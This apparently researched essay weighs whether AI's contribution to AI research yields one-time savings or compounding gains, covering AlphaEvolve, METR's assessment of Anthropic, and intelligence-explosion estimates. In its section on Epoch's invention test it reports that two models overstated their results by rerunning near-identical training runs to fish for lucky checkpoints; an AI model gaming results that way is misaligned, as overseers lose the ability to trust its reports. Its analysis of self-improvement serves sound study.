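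A benchmark's top score also limits how much improvement it can measure. After the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent had solved about 93 percent of the Polyglot tasks, no improver could have added more than about 7 points. If a search levels off there, its improver may be weak, or it may have few tasks left to solve. A harder benchmark reduces this problem, but gains from 20 to 30 percent and from 80 to 90 percent may still represent very different amounts of progress.

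Selection also makes small gains hard to judge. A search that tests dozens of agents and reports the best score tends to pick a lucky one, so the chosen agent should be scored on new tests. Hyperagents and the Huxley-Gödel Machine both passed such tests, but the tests measured the agents' scores at one point in time, not whether progress was speeding up.

All the main systems also keep the language model fixed, and Ord expects the gains from redesigning the software around a fixed model to run out soon. A plateau may therefore reflect the limits of the model rather than of self-improvement. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, it scored 9.5 points higher than with the older model, without any further search.

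No AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself as of July 2026, according to Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. Zitong Yang, whose doctoral research was on self-improving AI, was less optimistic. He said that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results. In the experiments above, people supplied the tests used to judge the results. Yang argued that without reliable tests, a self-improvement loop might stop after its first round.

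## Gains from AI in AI research, one-time or compounding

The self-rewriting agents all kept the language model that proposed their changes fixed. AI companies replace their language models every few months, and they increasingly use the current model to help build the next one. The closest counterpart to the self-optimizing compiler is an AI that speeds up the code used to train it.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

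Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which the company's language model, Gemini, proposes programs, automatic tests score them, and a database of earlier programs supplies material for the next proposals. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini's own training. This made the multiplication 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

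The two figures differ because the kernel is a small part of the training run. Running the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its time by about 19 percent. If that saving is 1 percent of the whole run, the kernel originally took about 5.3 percent of the run. One of the researchers told VentureBeat that they had optimized the kernel's running time by 23 percent. If he meant that the time fell by 23 percent, the kernel's share was about 4.3 percent. Even eliminating the kernel's time would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

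The faster kernel does the same job as the old one, so a Gemini trained with it for the same number of steps should be no better at finding kernels. Unlike the compiler's owners, Google can use the saved time to train the next model for longer. But a 1 percent saving makes very little difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace companies add 1 percent every two or three days.

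The faster kernel therefore provides a one-time saving. AlphaEvolve also discovered a rule for scheduling work in data centers that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, which gives researchers slightly more resources. The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers is the result most likely to help with later improvements. Optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, so engineers can optimize more kernels. However, each of those kernels also accounts for a limited share of the training time.

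Gains can be much larger on other code. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, had used AlphaEvolve to train its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. Gemini's training code probably had less waste left to remove, because a large team had already spent years optimizing it.

### Agents that tune training code

Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets an agent change a model's training code, run an experiment and keep the changes that help. On nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, the agent found an 11 percent improvement. According to *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist*, this came mostly from known fixes that nobody had applied to nanochat, such as adding a missing scaling factor and correcting badly chosen settings for the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. This kind of search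 can run out of improvements once the agent has applied the known fixes that help.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, tried something similar in August 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The AI agents had no internet access and started from code that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. None found a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results.

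That difference matters more for compounding than the records do, because it shows that a better model is also better at making improvements. Anthropic has measured this over a longer period. According to *When AI builds itself*, the company gives every new model the same test, which is to make the training code of a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

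All the models in this test start from the same code, which allows a fair comparison that many experiments with self-rewriting agents lacked. Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how much waste the starting code contains and do not apply to real training runs. The test also doesn't show why the later model was better. Anthropic's staff, chips and earlier models all contributed to Mythos Preview, and only the earlier models' contribution is feedback.

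### The limits of faster code

Kernels that already use 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. If such kernels take up 80 hours of a 100-hour training run, perfecting all of them would shorten the run to 60 hours, making it 1.67 times as fast. After that, no gains of this kind would remain.

The limit applies to a fixed calculation. A new algorithm can reduce the number of operations. AlphaEvolve found one that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. But most of the room for improvement seems to be elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. That is more than nine doublings, whereas a kernel at 50 percent efficiency can double its speed only once more.

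Much of that progress came from better model designs, training methods and data, which take longer to test than a faster kernel. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. If they are right, AI will improve fastest in some of the areas with the least left to gain.

### How strong the feedback is now

To find out whether AI research is above the threshold for compounding, Cunningham and colleagues need a measure of model capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130.

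Their calculation rests on two estimates:

- Doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, so one point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency.
- Efficiency has tripled each year while research effort, meaning people and chips together, has also tripled. So 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more effort.

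Each additional point therefore sustains the pace of progress if it makes research about 15 percent more productive. A smaller increase provides only part of what the next point requires, so progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the threshold.

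On these numbers, each point supplies about 60 percent of what the next one requires. This feedback is strong, but not enough for gains to compound unless resources also grow.

The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher. If the whole fourfold gain in productivity came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

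A second method also suggests that the feedback is rising. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. To get the effect on research overall, we multiply this by the share of research spending that goes into running AI. If the share is one fifth, a point is worth 3 to 6 percent. A point can be worth 15 percent only if the share is at least one half.

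Companies do not publish this share, but it is growing quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. In July, OpenAI said that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the resulting faster progress comes from using more resources. But if AI does a larger part of the research, the next improvement in AI will also speed up a larger part of it.

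### How far to trust the 15 and the 9

Two of the paper's contributors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The threshold is sensitive to estimates on which researchers disagree. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of efficiency each year, which covers only the first stage of training, pretraining. Estimates for the whole process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. Keeping the other assumptions the same, the threshold changes as follows:

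| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 22% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is below 9 percent and gains may already be compounding. But the threshold is well above 9 percent if research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which is likely for 2026 given the surge in spending on coding agents.

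The fourfold gain is probably too high. It is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2 to 4 percent. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. An engineer who works four times as fast also does not make the laboratory four times as productive, because it still depends on experiments that take as long as before.

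ECI scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, so a one-point gap between two neighboring models is very weak evidence that they differ in capability, and only averages over many data points are useful.

The weakest assumption may be that algorithms and computing power are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new algorithms apparently help only when companies also use more chips. A feedback loop that looks strong while the number of chips is growing could therefore weaken if that growth stopped.

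### The case for a software-only explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a later situation in which AI can do all the work of AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency.

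Eth and Davidson assess whether these gains compound by comparing past growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost of running them has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. They settle on an overall doubling time of about 6 months, or fourfold growth a year. If the number of researchers triples each year, efficiency rises 2.4-fold for every doubling of researchers, which is above the twofold threshold for compounding gains. Eth and Davidson conclude that an intelligence explosion is plausible and could produce far more advanced AI within months.

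Other fields have improved at very different speeds. Efficiency doubled every 15 or 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days in one video game, although the video game figure covers only a short period. In one analysis of algorithms in general, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades.

The main doubt is about what to count as research effort. Eth and Davidson count people, but companies have also bought far more chips for experiments. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs. If the extra experiments produced much of the past progress, then a large number of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the comparison implies. Eth and Davidson treat this as a major obstacle, along with the months it takes to train each new model. They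 reply that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less computing, so the same chips can handle more of them. They add that their figures leave out most new abilities, which may matter more than efficiency.

Their conclusion is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. The 9 percent comes from a period when people still did much of the research and AI could speed up only the rest. Once AI can do everything, that limit disappears, and feedback that was below the threshold could rise above it even if new ideas stay just as hard to find.

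### Whether AI can invent a training method

How close AI is to doing all of AI research depends on whether it can find new methods as well as tune existing ones. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent something as good as SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat.

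Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. That figure fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye corrected for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains from outside the task. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that one run would do well by luck, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that used such results would have to check every one, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

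Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial copy of the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up. Neither matched the original, even with the right idea.

The test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye note that models would have done much worse a year earlier. Still, the result suggests that in late 2026 AI contributed more to carrying out research than to inventing methods.

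An earlier experiment at Anthropic had a better outcome. Claude agents worked on how to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

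Evidence about AI's research judgment is weaker than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had selected those 129 decisions because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

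### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside measurement of how much AI speeds up an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, chips, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

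The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

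*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80 percent.

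Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubled pace would not show that gains compound. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would bring 10 points of progress a year, and each point makes research productive enough to bring another half point. The 10 points then lead to 5 more, those to 2.5, and so on, approaching a total of 20, in the same series as for an optimizer with a time limit. Feedback only half as strong as compounding requires is therefore enough to double the pace, and the pace stays doubled as long as staff and chips keep growing at the old rate. If they stopped growing, progress would slow.

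By the same sum, feedback at 60 percent of the threshold, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. That is within the range METR considered likely, 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which corresponds to feedback at 23 to 67 percent of the threshold. That whole range is therefore consistent with feedback below the threshold. It is also consistent with feedback that has just passed the threshold, because the pace would take time to respond.

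The pace after the doubling is therefore more informative than the doubling itself. If the feedback stays where it is, the pace should level off. If it rises from one half of the threshold to three quarters, the pace will double again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figures are not enough to determine whether it will compound.

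Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold, but for the speed of progress. Cotra explains that the company reaches it when progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can cross such a threshold with feedback half as strong as compounding requires.

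Other data from Anthropic show how the gains may run into limits. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. In a discussion of an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader considered a case where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that work took half of the engineers' time, they could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now write more code for each result, or that AI has also sped up the other work. Human review of the code has already become a bottleneck.

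Public records differ from Anthropic's internal data. In August, METR (2026) examined past records on seven optimization problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a chess program and a test of data compression. Language models had contributed to the records on two of the problems, but none of the seven showed a clear acceleration. Some of these problems may be close to their limits, and the people working on them have far fewer chips than Anthropic. The result is still hard to reconcile with a general acceleration in finding better algorithms. It fits better with gains from large budgets or from kinds of research that the seven records do not cover.

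### A test that would separate the three

A one-time saving, growing resources and compounding feedback can all make a company's models improve faster. To tell them apart, a company could run the push test on its own research. It would give similar teams the same number of people and chips, the same starting code and the same time, but AI models of different generations. With three models that are 5 ECI points apart, the teams' productivity should look like this:

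| Source of progress | Oldest model | 5 points better | 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only faster code or more chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback of 9% per point | 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Feedback of 15% per point | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the first row, cheaper training or larger budgets produced the newer models, but those models are no better at research, so the advantage disappears once every team has the same resources. It takes at least three generations to show whether the gain per point is rising or falling.

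The company would also have to measure how quickly improvements become harder to find, since the 15 percent figure is only an estimate. It could give teams the same AI model, start some from the 2024 training code and others from today's, and compare how much work each needs to improve efficiency by another 15 percent. Gains compound if a point of capability raises productivity more than it raises the work needed for the next point.

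Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomized trial of how extra AI capability affects productivity. Such a trial would put a company in a race at a disadvantage, because some of its researchers would have to work for months with an outdated model. For one part of the problem, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a simpler substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help little, then experiments are the bottleneck, and more capable AI researchers would not help much either.
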